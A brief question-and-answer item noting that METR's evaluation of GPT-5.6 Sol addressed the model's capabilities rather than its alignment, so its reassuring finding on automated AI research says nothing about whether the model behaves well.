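- What did the evaluator decline to say? METR wrote that its work on GPT-5.6 Sol focused on the model's capabilities and not on its alignment, so its reassuring conclusion about automated AI research does not show that the model is well behaved.
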